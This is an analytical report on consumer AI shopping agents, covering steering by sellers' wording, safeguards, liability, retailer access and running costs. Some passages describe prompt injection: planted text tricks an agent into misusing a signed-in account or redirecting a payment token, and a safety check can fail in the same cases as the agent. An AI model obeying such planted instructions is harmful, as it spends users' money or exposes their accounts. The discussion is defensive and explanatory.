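Shopping agents base their choices partly on text written by sellers. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters by altering the pages of a simulated shop before agents read them. Each agent had two similar products open in separate tabs and had to put one in the basket. The team varied which product came first and sometimes added a line below a product's title, such as one claiming the product was a best seller or available only for the next hour.

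The team tested 17 models in more than 80,000 trials and had 30 people each make 50 choices between the same products. Each figure below is the percentage-point change in the chance of choosing a product.

| What changed | Effect on people |
|---|---|
| Position | 4 |
| Rating | 5 |
| Price | 9.4 |
| Added line | 9.9 |

The effects on agents were often three to ten times as large, and the biggest exceeded 90 points. Some of that sensitivity is useful, since most people would want an agent to choose the cheaper of two similar products, and the main trials gave the agents no other preferences to follow. The effects of position and sales talk are more troubling because they can change the choice without making the product better for the user.

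In a follow-up study, *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured the influence of sales talk in money. They showed models two products with the same price, rating and specifications, but added one sentence to the description of one of them. They then raised that product's price until the model recommended it only half the time. If the price had to rise 10% to reach that point, the sentence was worth 10% of the price to the seller.

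Although six of the tested additions each won at least 95% of the time at equal prices, their monetary value ranged from 1.6% to 21.4% of the price, or $1.60 to $21.40 on a $100 pair of headphones. One of the most valuable was "9 out of 10 buyers keep it", when the rival's description had "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", which is the same return rate. Other additions, such as a sentence about 10,000 customers, may be informative if true.

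Buecheler and colleagues ran the full set of sentences only on GPT-4o, which was already an old model, and asked for a one-word recommendation. Newer agents that read reviews and know their user's tastes may be harder to sway. But even small losses would matter. If a weekly grocery order costs $120 and steering adds 5%, the user loses $6 a week, which is most of the $8 gain estimated earlier for delegating it.

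The company running an assistant can also steer what people buy. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) summarises two experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 participants. People chose randomly selected "sponsored" e-books much more often when a chatbot actively promoted them than when the books appeared as sponsored search results. People showed no clear sign of valuing their books less afterwards, as measured by whether they would rather keep the book or take a dollar. Participants still made the final choice, but an agent with enough authority could buy the sponsored product itself.

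### What OpenAI's safeguards cover

OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes several layers of protection. Each dot has its own computer, which should limit the damage if it opens a malicious file. Users can set Custom Rules about what the dot may do, and a separate check runs before it acts.

Since 2 December, dots have also been able to sign in to websites with saved passwords. The user approves each saved login once, and the dot then stays signed in until the session expires, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's help pages. As with ChatGPT Work, the model doesn't see a password supplied by the password manager 1Password, so a tricked dot couldn't reveal it, but it could still misuse the open account.

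For that reason, the limits on what a dot can do after signing in matter more. OpenAI says dots are designed to ask before making a payment or booking, and that users have to change passwords and transfer money themselves. Users can also make a dot ask before it opens each new website. Xcelcor suggests starting with a site where a mistake would do little harm and leaving the bank for later. OpenAI says its defences reduce the risk from planted instructions but don't eliminate it.

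A second check adds less protection if it tends to fail in the same cases as the agent. Suppose an agent follows 2% of planted instructions and the check misses 10% of the resulting actions. If the failures are independent, only 0.2% of the instructions get through. But text that fools one model may well fool another, and some of the strategies in the competition worked across several model families. If the check missed half of the resulting actions, 1% of the instructions would get through.

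Custom rules help most with overstepping. Romain Huet, OpenAI's head of developer experience, told Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s Dots are coming up against the price of privacy*, that he lets his dot sort his email and draft replies but has instructed it never to send anything. Such a rule works only if the model follows it. Giving the agent permission to read mail but not send it is safer, where the connected app allows that.

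None of this does much to prevent steering. If an agent proposes $110 headphones, the user sees the correct price and approves, without learning that an equally good pair cost $100. An approval request that also showed the best rejected alternative would help, but it would take longer to read.

### The cost of asking permission

Approval steps use up some of the time that delegation is supposed to save. Ten requests of 30 seconds each would take up five of the 22 minutes saved on the weekly grocery order, not counting the interruptions.

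People can also approve requests without really reading them. Suppose that one proposed action in 500 is harmful. Reading the request carefully takes 30 seconds and catches 80% of harmful actions, while skimming takes two seconds and catches 20%. With time worth $30 an hour, the average cost per action, including both the user's time and the remaining losses, would be:

| What the user does | If a harmful action costs $50 | If it costs $500 |
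|---|---|---|
| Gets no request | $0.10 | $1.00 |
| Skims the request | $0.10 | $0.82 |
| Reads it carefully | $0.27 | $0.45 |

In this invented example, asking about small actions gains nothing, because skimming is no better than having no approval step and careful reading costs more than it saves. For large actions, careful reading cuts the cost by more than half. But someone who gets forty trivial requests for each important one will probably learn to skim them all, so an agent that asks less often could be safer. It would have to recognise which actions are expensive or hard to undo, and ask only about those.

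### What an always-on agent has to see

An agent can't warn its user that a delayed flight clashes with a dinner unless it can see both. To notice such problems without being asked, it needs continuing access to email, calendars and messages, much of which will be unrelated to the problems it finds. That access also increases what an attacker could steal.

Agents also collect other people's information. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, argues that people who write to a dot user never agreed to let an AI read their messages. She told a conference in October that Muse records users' contacts and when they talk to each other, which could endanger a human rights worker in an authoritarian country who is trying to send information abroad. Signal competes with Meta's WhatsApp, but her point about consent applies whichever company makes the agent, because a user who accepts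 the risk to their own inbox can't really accept it for everyone who writes to them.

Huet advises building trust gradually, perhaps by connecting a calendar first, then the work chat app Slack, then Gmail. That lets users stop before they reach their most sensitive accounts, though an agent with only a calendar can't do much. It is also hard to take information back. Xcelcor reports that users can't currently view or delete a dot's individual memories. Turning off memory in ChatGPT stops it from sharing new memories with the dot, but the dot keeps what it already has. On personal plans, a separate setting controls whether OpenAI can use a dot's actions and data from connected apps to train its models.

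### Who pays for a wrong purchase?

The user would probably bear the loss from many of an agent's mistaken purchases, because payment rules mainly protect people from payments they didn't authorise. Lawmakers wrote most of these rules before consumer agents existed, so predicting how courts will apply them is partly guesswork.

In the United States, nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which lets software form a binding contract even if nobody reviewed what it did. A shop can usually hold a user to an order placed by their agent. Federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use to $50, but the limit doesn't cover use by someone with actual, implied or apparent authority. A user who saved a card for an agent to spend with would have trouble arguing that the agent had no authority. Debit card rules contain a similar exception for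 people the customer gave access to, at least until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting those people's payments.

Federal law also gives buyers no general right to return an online purchase just because it was the wrong choice, so the user depends on the shop's return policy. If the shop sends something other than what the agent ordered, the user can dispute the charge as usual.

EU shoppers are better protected when an agent picks the wrong goods. They have 14 days after delivery to cancel most online purchases without giving a reason, though they may have to pay the return postage. This covers a kettle in the wrong colour, but not fresh food, made-to-order goods or a hotel room booked for particular dates. Much of what agents are supposed to buy falls under those exceptions.

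EU banks must generally refund unauthorised payments, and customers usually lose at most €50 unless they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. The law also requires customers to approve many online payments with two proofs of identity, such as their phone and a fingerprint. But once a customer has approved a payment, the bank can argue that it was authorised, even if the agent chose the wrong product.

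Prompt injection is a harder case on both sides of the Atlantic. The user didn't want the payment, but the agent made it using access the user had provided. The user could argue that a fraudster was responsible, and the bank could reply that the user had given the agent authority to pay. In the EU, the outcome might depend on whether the user was grossly negligent in giving the agent that access after reading warnings about such attacks.

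Users could also try to recover the money from the AI company, but its terms of service will usually limit what it owes. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to software released from 9 December 2026 and compensates people for injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not for a bad purchase. If the user approved the purchase, the company can cite that approval in its defence. Someone who paid $10 too much because of a seller's wording may have no claim, since they got the headphones they agreed to buy at the agreed price.

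## Will shops, apps and payment companies let outside agents in?

Even a user who accepts these risks can't delegate an errand if the shop blocks the agent. Amazon began blocking Meta's Muse agent on 20 September 2026, 12 days after its launch. Customers who sent Muse to shop there got a popup about an unauthorised agent breaking Amazon's terms.

The mildest way for a site to keep agents out is to list them as unwelcome in a public file called robots.txt. Amazon did this in November 2025 with two programs that OpenAI uses to fetch and index web pages. The file has no legal force and a program can ignore it, as EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* points out. To enforce a block, the site's servers have to refuse pages to any visitor they identify as an agent.

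Logins are another barrier. An agent can usually read prices without an account, but it can't view the user's past orders or return a parcel until the user signs in for it, perhaps with a code from their phone.

A site that wants agents to use it can offer them a structured connection. Apps inside ChatGPT use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking models to other software, according to Tech Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Superapp Is a Bid to Own Agentic Commerce* (2026). The site decides what its connection can do, so a shop could let agents search its stock but not pay.

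### What a shop gains and loses

An agent can bring a shop new customers, but it doesn't look at adverts or buy on impulse. Suppose a shop earns $4 on the goods in a typical order and another $5 from brands that pay to appear in its search results. An order from an agent that ignores the adverts earns only the $4. The shop gains $4 if it would otherwise have missed the order, but loses $5 if the customer would otherwise have ordered directly.

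In this invented example, a shop profits from admitting agents only if more than 56% of the agents' orders are new. If the agent's maker also charges the shop $2 an order, the threshold rises to 78%. A shop that sells no advertising and pays no fee gains from any new order, which may be why small shops are more willing than Amazon to admit agents.

SiliconANGLE (2025) suggested that Amazon's real concern could be tens of billions of dollars in advertising. Perplexity made a similar argument in court, accusing Amazon of wanting to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads (Atkins (2026), in *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Amazon also has a longer-term reason to resist. Scot Wingo, who runs a company that helps retailers sell through agents, told Modern Retail (2025) that Amazon "doesn't want to just be the back end of the internet".

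Other merchants have similar worries. In a PYMNTS and Visa survey of 1,185 merchants in the United States, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, respondents wanted clear liability rules, protection for customer data, and agents that don't steer shoppers to competitors. That last demand conflicts with many users' desire for an agent that finds them a better deal elsewhere.

Agent makers want access to every company, because each one that keeps agents out makes them less useful. This matters most for chores that involve many companies, which are otherwise among the best to delegate. If 90% of companies admit agents, the chance that all five companies needed for a chore will do so is only 59% (0.9⁵), assuming they decide independently.

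### From blocking to partnership

By autumn 2026, large companies had chosen very different policies.

| Company | Treatment of outside agents |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Blocks them from its store |
| Tapestry | Sells through Google's AI tools, but keeps agents off its own checkout |
| Walmart | Appears in ChatGPT and Gemini, but its own assistant handles the basket |
| Uber, DoorDash, Airbnb | Build in-app assistants without shutting outside agents out |
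| Shopify | Opens its merchants' stores to Muse through its Shop Pay checkout |
| QVC | Lets agents complete purchases |

*AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (PYMNTS, 2026) is the main source for the retailers' policies, and *Meta partners with Shopify to bring Shop Pay checkout to Muse AI* (Albu, 2026) is the source for Shopify's.

Amazon blocked Muse after Meta declined to remove Amazon's store from it. Amazon says agents should respect a business's decision about whether to take part, just as food delivery apps should with restaurants. It also says that Muse doesn't identify itself, appears to store customers' login details, scrapes account data and bypasses personalised recommendations (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*).

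Meta says Muse can't see passwords. Meta and Amazon could both be right about the logins, because Meta's cloud computer can store a password without showing it to the model. Amazon would then be objecting to Meta holding the password at all.

Amazon has its own assistant to promote. In May 2026 it put Alexa for Shopping into its search bar, where the assistant answers some queries by default, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026). Customers had to click an icon to open its predecessor, Rufus. Amazon also plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

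Walmart has compromised by putting its assistant, Sparky, inside other companies' chatbots. The customer signs in to a Walmart account, and Sparky synchronises the basket and completes the sale in Walmart's system. This way, the chatbot brings in the customer, and Walmart keeps the customer's data and the chance to suggest extra items.

DoorDash customers can already order by text message or have the company's assistant build a grocery basket from photos, so an outside agent has less to offer them. DoorDash, Uber and Airbnb also risk little by letting outside agents in while those agents place so few orders. This openness may not last, because an agent that checked every ride app for the lowest fare would threaten Uber much more than one that just booked an Uber.

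### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon reportedly asked Perplexity in late 2024 to stop using agents on its site. Perplexity agreed, but started again with its Comet browser. Amazon sued in November 2025 and won a preliminary injunction in March 2026 that temporarily barred Comet's assistant from Amazon accounts. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended the injunction and then threw it out on 4 August.

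The appeal depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers when Comet shops there. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The court held that "whoever" means a person, and that the assistant is a tool, "however advanced" (Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026)). It therefore decided that the user was accessing Amazon's computers. Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason.

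Comet's design was crucial to this decision. The browser runs on the user's own computer and requests pages from Amazon. It sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to click. The court accepted that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). Amazon had relied on Facebook's earlier win against Power Ventures, a service that kept working through users' accounts after Facebook objected, but the judges found that case too different to settle this one.

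Muse may not get the same protection. It runs on a cloud computer owned by Meta, its maker, so Meta's computer requests the page. A court could still decide that the user is in control, but it couldn't rely on the same facts. The Ninth Circuit also limited its ruling to the evidence before it and set no general rule for agents, according to Retail Insight Network.

Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that site owners are best placed to guard against "rogue actions" by agents (MLex, 2026). The court left its ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

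The case then returned to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. It accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court that its servers did not contact Amazon's when they did. If Amazon can show this contact took place, it would undermine the main factual basis for the ruling. Amazon now relies more on contract law, since customers agree to its terms when they use the site. The court does not seem to have ruled on the new complaint yet.

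The August ruling doesn't oblige Amazon to serve agents. Perplexity won protection from one kind of lawsuit, but Amazon can still try to detect agents and block them. It could also, in principle, suspend customers who keep sending them.

### How an agent proves it may pay

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a particular coat for no more than $180. The shop first needs to identify the agent, which otherwise looks like either the customer or a bot testing stolen cards. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, the agent attaches a cryptographic signature to its request, and the shop checks the signature against a list of approved agents.

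The next step is proving that the user agreed to the purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol does this with signed records called mandates. Users sign for the exact basket if they are present, or can sign conditions in advance if they won't be, such as the coat, the $180 limit and a deadline. Signing in advance saves more time but leaves more to the agent's judgement. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on 13 November, asks the user to approve each purchase with a check such as Face ID.

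The agent then needs a way to pay that would be of little use to a thief. It receives a token, a number that stands in for the user's card. The issuer can restrict the token to one shop, one amount and a short period. If planted text tricks the agent into sending a $180 token elsewhere, the payment should fail. The agent could still buy the wrong coat within those limits.

If something goes wrong, the shop, the bank and the wallet company can use these records to work out who made the mistake. ChatGPT Wallet users keep their existing card protections, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet* (2026).

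Several schemes cover different parts of this process.

| Scheme | Main backers | What it standardises |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | OpenAI and Stripe | Checkout between an agent and a shop |
| Agent Payments Protocol | Google | Proof of what the user agreed to |
| Universal Commerce Protocol | Google, Shopify and large retailers | Product search, checkout and after-sales service |
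| Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa | Proof of the agent's identity |
| Agent Pay | Mastercard | Registered agents and the tokens they pay with |
| Personal Agent Protocol (in development) | Meta, with Shopify and Walmart | Dealings between a person's agent and a business's agent |

The open protocols let any shop or agent maker build a connection, but each shop has to do some work to support them. Visa and Mastercard already reach most shops through their card systems and set the rules for disputed payments. The schemes can work together, so an agent might use Google's protocol to record consent and a Mastercard token to pay. None of them forces a shop to accept an agent, however well the agent identifies itself.

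Muse already combines several methods. It pays through Link, a digital wallet from the payment company Stripe, and the user approves each purchase in the chat. Link can pay more than a million businesses directly and issues a virtual card for use elsewhere, according to FinWave Japan's *Stripeのデジタルウォレット「Link」、MetaのAI「Muse」の代理決済に対応* (2026). An inspection of Muse's code also found a route that sends Shopify orders through the Universal Commerce Protocol.

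Link's purchase protection fills some of the gap left by card rules. Its help page lists cover of up to £250 for returns without a fee, £500 for damage, loss or theft, £500 for price drops, and £1,000 under a refund guarantee. These are limits on claims rather than on spending. Rijo (2026), in *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp, US only*, notes that the help page doesn't quite match a product launched only in the United States, so American users would need to check the terms before relying on those amounts.

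Muse's spending limits are less clear. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had to get Stripe to raise "credit limits" in the first week because volumes were higher than expected. He didn't give the old or new limit (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). His reference to volumes suggests a cap on Muse's total spending rather than on each user's, but he didn't say so.

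Zuckerberg also said that shopping was the most common use of Muse and that the average purchase was over $200. That is much more than a typical meal order, so people may be using Muse for purchases where delegation saves more trouble. But he didn't say how many purchases people made. Only one purchase for every 200 people who have set up Muse would mean 50,000 purchases. At $200 each, they would total $10 million, which could exceed a cautious starting limit.

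### What happened to checkout in ChatGPT

OpenAI's first attempt to put payments into ChatGPT, Instant Checkout, launched in autumn 2025 and lasted only a few months. It let people buy from participating shops without leaving the chat. At launch it handled one item at a time.

Walmart began offering about 200,000 products through OpenAI's in-chat checkout in November 2025. *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms* (Albu, 2026) reports that shoppers were roughly a third as likely to buy in the chat as when they clicked through to Walmart's own site. A senior Walmart official called the experience unsatisfying, and by March 2026 the company had replaced the checkout with its own shopping assistant, Sparky.

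The comparison may exaggerate the problem, because people who click through to a shop may already be keener to buy. Even so, if 30 of every 1,000 shoppers buy on Walmart's site and 10 buy in the chat, the chat needs three times as many shoppers to produce the same sales. Many Walmart customers had already saved their cards and addresses, so Instant Checkout saved them only a few clicks, and it took away the basket and product pages they were used to.

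By March, OpenAI had turned to helping people find and compare products. On 11 November, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Shifts ChatGPT Business Push to Discovery After Discontinuing Checkout Initiative* (2026) described new business tools that continued this approach, for company profiles and for answering customers' questions. Two days later, OpenAI returned to payments with ChatGPT Wallet.

Instant Checkout let people buy from shops inside the chat, while the wallet lets a dot pay for them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'*, reports that the dot pays with tokens, without access to the card details. American Express, Mastercard and Visa are partners, but the wallet is initially open only to American subscribers to the expensive Pro plan. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users and nearly 100 million paying ones, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets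 AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026), so most can't use the wallet yet. The wallet is too new to show whether people who disliked buying in a chat will let a dot buy for them.

### Is access or demand the main limit?

Weak demand probably holds agents back more than blocked access does. Osmonbekov reports that Uber, DoorDash and Airbnb got almost no orders from agents, even though the companies weren't shutting them out. Walmart let people buy some of its products inside ChatGPT, but shoppers were more likely to buy on Walmart's own site. Comet's users rarely asked its agent to buy goods in 2025, months before any court barred the agent from Amazon. Because that evidence counts requests, a block could have lowered the count only by discouraging people from asking.

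Access already matters to some people, though. People use Muse mostly for shopping, but it can't access Amazon, an obvious place to send it. In the PYMNTS figures, 59.7% of shoppers' most recent AI-assisted purchases ended on Amazon's website. If people keep buying there and Amazon keeps agents out, agents could complete at most about 40% of such purchases, however good they become.

Poor access can also reduce demand. An agent that has to click through a website is slower and more likely to fail than one with a good structured connection, and a user whose first task is stopped by a popup may not try a second. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, expects agents to stop navigating websites the way people do as businesses build connections for them, though she thinks adoption "will likely be uneven".

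The best test would compare agents' share of orders at shops that fully admit them, such as QVC, with their share at similar shops that only partly admit them. Nobody seems to have published those figures. If the share were tiny even at the fully open shops, limited access could hardly be the main problem.

Amazon could also change its policy as demand for shopping agents grows. It loses very few sales by blocking agents while they place so few orders. If one customer in twenty began buying elsewhere because Amazon blocked their agent, the company would have a much stronger reason to negotiate, probably on terms that protected its advertising.

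## What does a consumer agent cost to run, and who pays?

At the list prices that AI companies charged developers in late 2026, a chatbot answer usually cost a few cents at most, while an everyday agent task cost between ten cents and $20. Those prices presumably include some profit, so what a company itself spends on computing to run the model, called the inference cost, is probably lower. Companies don't seem to publish their inference costs for consumer agents, so list prices are the best substitute.

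### Why an errand costs more than an answer

AI companies charge by the token, a chunk of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word. These tokens are unrelated to the payment tokens that stand in for a card. The companies charge more per token for text a model writes than for text it reads. To suggest a breakfast menu, a chatbot might read 3,000 tokens, including the company's instructions and the earlier conversation, and write 400.

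An agent that orders the breakfast calls the model at every step, and each time the model has to read everything that has happened so far. Suppose the errand starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and takes 50 steps, each adding 2,000 tokens, such as the text of a web page or a screenshot converted to tokens. By the last step, the model is reading 108,000 tokens to decide on one click. Over the whole errand it reads nearly 3 million tokens, most of them repeated from earlier steps. If it writes 200 tokens a step, it writes only 10,000 in total.

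Caching makes this much cheaper. The company stores the processed form of text the model has already read and charges less to reuse it. Cached input for GPT-6.1 Sol costs $0.10 per million tokens, 95% less than new input, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*. The table applies prices from that page and from Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) to the invented breakfast.

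| Model | Menu only | Whole errand, no caching | Whole errand, full caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $0.05 | $30.00 | $4.42 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $0.04 | $24.00 | $2.40 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $0.01 | $6.00 | $0.60 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.0005 | $0.30 | $0.04 |

The example assumes full caching, which is optimistic. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers for different kinds of people, 68% of input tokens came from the cache, compared with 96% in the example. At 68%, the errand would cost $2.19 on GPT-6.2 Sol. Caches also expire, so an agent that waits an hour for its user's approval may have to reread everything at full price.

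Agents have to read more for personal tasks. OpenAI let the model search the user's entire ChatGPT history in LifeVal, its test of everyday tasks. The model met only a third of the criteria that depended on past conversations, so much of that reading was probably wasted.

An agent may also need its own cloud computer. If one costs two cents an hour, leaving it on all month costs $14.40, while two hours a day costs $1.20. Background work also adds up, since an agent that checks an inbox every hour makes 720 checks in 30 days. If it reads 10,000 new tokens and writes 200 each time, the checks cost about $16 on GPT-6.2 Sol but $0.79 on GPT-6 Luna. It would make sense to have the smaller model check the inbox and call the larger one only when something needs doing.

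### What the tests measured

Measured costs vary as widely as the invented ones. *Cost per task*, from the anonymous website LLM Suite, gave six slightly older models the same word problem. Huang and colleagues priced the tasks in EverydayBench, their test on the live web. *OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크* took the LifeVal figures from OpenAI's charts, which show the company's own estimates. The ShellBench row repeats the two figures given earlier.

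| Job | Cost at list prices |
|---|---|
| Answering a word problem | $0.00075 to $0.0104 |
| EverydayBench task | $0.10 (GPT-5.6 Luna), $0.87 (GPT-6 Sol) |
| ShellBench task | $0.17 and $1.01 (two OpenAI models) |
| PersonaCUABench run | $0.26 to $3.26, average $1.60 |
| LifeVal task, maximum effort | $9.65 (GPT-5.6), $20.04 (GPT-6 Astra) |

These tests cover different tasks, so readers can't use the table to rank the models. The PersonaCUABench figures don't include the discount for cached tokens. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the discount would cut input costs by about 61%.

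On hard tasks, the text a model reads seems to cost more than the text it writes. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort on a set of benchmarks and found that it cost $3.26 and wrote 27,000 tokens per task. At $50 per million tokens, the output cost $1.35, so most of the other $1.91 presumably went on input.

A more expensive model isn't always worth its price. On EverydayBench, GPT-5.6 Luna passed 25 of 77 tasks and GPT-6 Sol passed 30, but Sol cost nearly nine times as much, so each extra pass cost about $12. That is well worth it for the insurance comparison, where a failure costs the user $110, but not for a meal order.

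On a flat subscription, however, the company pays for the computing, so it has a reason to choose the cheaper model even when the user, who has to deal with any failure, would gladly spend another dollar on a better one.

Spending more on reasoning has uneven results too. GPT-6 Sol cost five times as much to run at its highest reasoning setting as at its lowest, and its pass rate rose from 30% to 45%. But going from "high" to "extra high" added 22% to the cost, and the model passed two fewer tasks. The harness, the software around the model, also affects cost and pass rate. GPT-6 Sol passed fewer tasks in Qwen Code than in Codex and cost almost twice as much per task, even though it used a higher reasoning setting in Codex.

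### "Unsustainably high"

In November 2026, two companies, one of them SpaceX, said publicly that their agents used a lot of computing. On 1 November, a Grok Bot user asked Elon Musk on X to reset a usage allowance that had run out four days early. Musk replied that the cost of serving the agent "was unsustainably high relative to revenue" (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Grok Bot is growing fast*). SpaceX had apparently cut the amount of computing available to each user. Some users called the cut a "rug pull", according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk says Grok Bot was throttled because costs were ‘unsustainably high’*.

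Grok Bot's popularity made the problem worse. It had 800,000 paid weekly users in October, twice as many as in September, and Musk said they were using it more each week. On a flat plan, extra use raises costs but not revenue. SpaceX also rents computing to Anthropic and Google, and it can't rent out the capacity that Grok Bot uses. But businesses were the fastest-growing group of customers, so Musk's remark is better evidence about agents in general than about household errands.

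The next day, Adam Fry, who runs ChatGPT's consumer business, told reporters that dots were "on the compute heavy side". At the time, people needed the $100-a-month Pro plan to get one. Forlini (2026) reports in *Musk says Grok Bot's costs are 'unsustainably high'* that Fry said offering dots to many more people would take a breakthrough in efficiency, which he expected. His colleague Romain Huet instead told Nolan that dots went first to businesses and Pro subscribers because they would get the most value from the product.

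According to Eastmoney's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg told analysts that Meta's Muse is costly to run and that the company expects to make its computing ten times more efficient within a year. He hopes for high profits within several years.

None of the three executives gave a cost per user. Still, companies rarely volunteer that a popular new product is expensive to run, so these statements are more credible than most company claims about efficiency.

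### How dots reached the $20 plan

OpenAI began cutting the cost of running dots the day after Fry's dinner with reporters. Until then, GPT-6 Astra had handled every task. A new router sends some tasks to smaller models, including GPT-6.1 Terra. Terra costs a tenth as much per token as Astra and does about as well on a test of professional computer tasks, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra*.

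The saving depends mostly on how much work stays with the expensive model. If Terra takes 70% of the tokens at a tenth of the price, the total falls to 37% of what it was, and most of that is for the 30% of tokens the expensive model still handles. Switching models mid-task also adds cost, because one model generally can't use another's cache.

On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Sol, which it says outscores GPT-6 Astra on LifeVal at about one-seventh of the cost. Lower list prices could explain the entire cost reduction. Sol's price is a fifth of Astra's for new input and output, and a tenth for cached input. In the breakfast example, Sol costs about one-seventh as much as Astra for the same number of tokens.

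A lower price could mean that OpenAI needs less computing or that it accepts less profit. Franzen (2026) reports in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* that OpenAI had already cut its prices for new input and output to this level when it launched GPT-6 Sol in September, and that it credited the cut to better inference and caching. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says that both new models also need fewer output tokens on demanding tasks.

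*OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that early testers were less impressed, complaining of unproductive loops and tasks that ended too soon. An agent stuck in a loop uses tokens without making progress, and one that stops early looks cheap but leaves the user to finish the job. OpenAI thinks some testers missed last-minute improvements.

On 2 December, OpenAI added dots to the $20-a-month Plus plan and opened them to users in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. OpenAI says it has now had the breakthrough Fry was waiting for (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*), though a month is a very short time for that. Another explanation is competition. Most people can use Muse for free, and OpenAI may have been willing to lose money on some subscribers to keep up.

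Costs could fall again in 2027, when OpenAI plans to use its own chip, Jalapeño, on a large scale (Nusca (2026), in *Will compute curtail the personal AI agent push?*).

### A month of errands

If a Plus subscriber delegates three tasks a day at $0.25 each, the tasks cost $22.50 over 30 days, more than the $20 monthly fee. At one-seventh of that cost, they come to $3.21, which leaves most of the fee to cover ordinary chat.

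But the $0.25 is a made-up figure, and OpenAI's one-seventh ratio comes from much bigger jobs. A LifeVal task cost about $20 on GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort. If the same ratio holds for LifeVal, GPT-6.2 Sol would do the task for about $2.86, and three a day would cost about $258 a month. Hardly anyone would need jobs like finding a nanny that often, though. Two a month would cost less than $6, which a $20 plan could cover.

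A company can also lose money on some subscribers and still profit overall. Suppose 80 of every 100 subscribers delegate five tasks a month and the other 20 delegate 200. At $0.25 a task, each heavy user costs $50 and pays $20, but the whole group costs $1,100 and pays $2,000. The company could still lose money if light users cancel and heavy ones stay. Usage limits protect against this, so on a flat plan the size of the allowance matters as much as the monthly fee. A company can raise the effective price by cutting the allowance and keeping the fee the same, as happened with Grok Bot.

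Prices should keep falling. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. After a year at that rate, the $0.25 task would cost about two cents, and the monthly bill would drop to $1.73. Meta's tenfold target for Muse is slightly below this trend.

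But Epoch's estimate is for a fixed level of quality, and customers may want better models as they come out. GPT-6 Astra cost about 60% more per task than GPT-5.6 Sol when both ran at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis. Someone delegating a tax return will probably want the best model available rather than last year's at a thirteenth of the price.

People also give a cheaper agent more to do. At one-seventh of the cost per task, 21 tasks a day would bring the bill back to $22.50. Nobody is likely to type 21 requests a day, but one hourly routine runs 24 times. Whether the total bill falls therefore depends largely on background work, where the company has more control because it can decide how often an agent checks for changes and which model does the checking.

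### Subscribers, advertisers and merchants

The company can charge the user, sell advertising, or take a cut of what the agent buys. The table compares monthly income per user, using the assumptions explained below.

| Who pays | Income per user | Tasks covered at $0.25 | Tasks covered at one-seventh of that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriber | $20.00 | 80 | 560 |
| Advertiser | $0.86 | 3 | 24 |
| Merchant | $4.00 | 16 | 112 |

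Subscriptions bring in the most per person, but few people pay. Nearly 100 million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users do, or about 8%, and some of them are on cheaper plans than Plus. If OpenAI gave everyone an agent, each paying user would have to support about 11 others. One task a week for each of those 11 people would cost nearly $12 a month at $0.25 a task, but only $1.70 at the lower cost. A free agent with a tight limit therefore looks affordable only at the lower cost.

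More people might pay for an agent than pay for a chatbot. In OpenAI's LifeVal survey, the values people gave for shopping tasks added up to $267 a year, or about $22 a month. But they were valuing an imaginary perfect assistant, and OpenAI discarded more than half of the responses because people failed its comprehension or attention checks. The share of Americans who paid for a major AI service in April 2026, 2.9%, is a safer guide to what people will pay now.

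A subscription gives the company a reason to serve the user rather than a seller, but the most profitable subscribers are those who delegate hardly anything.

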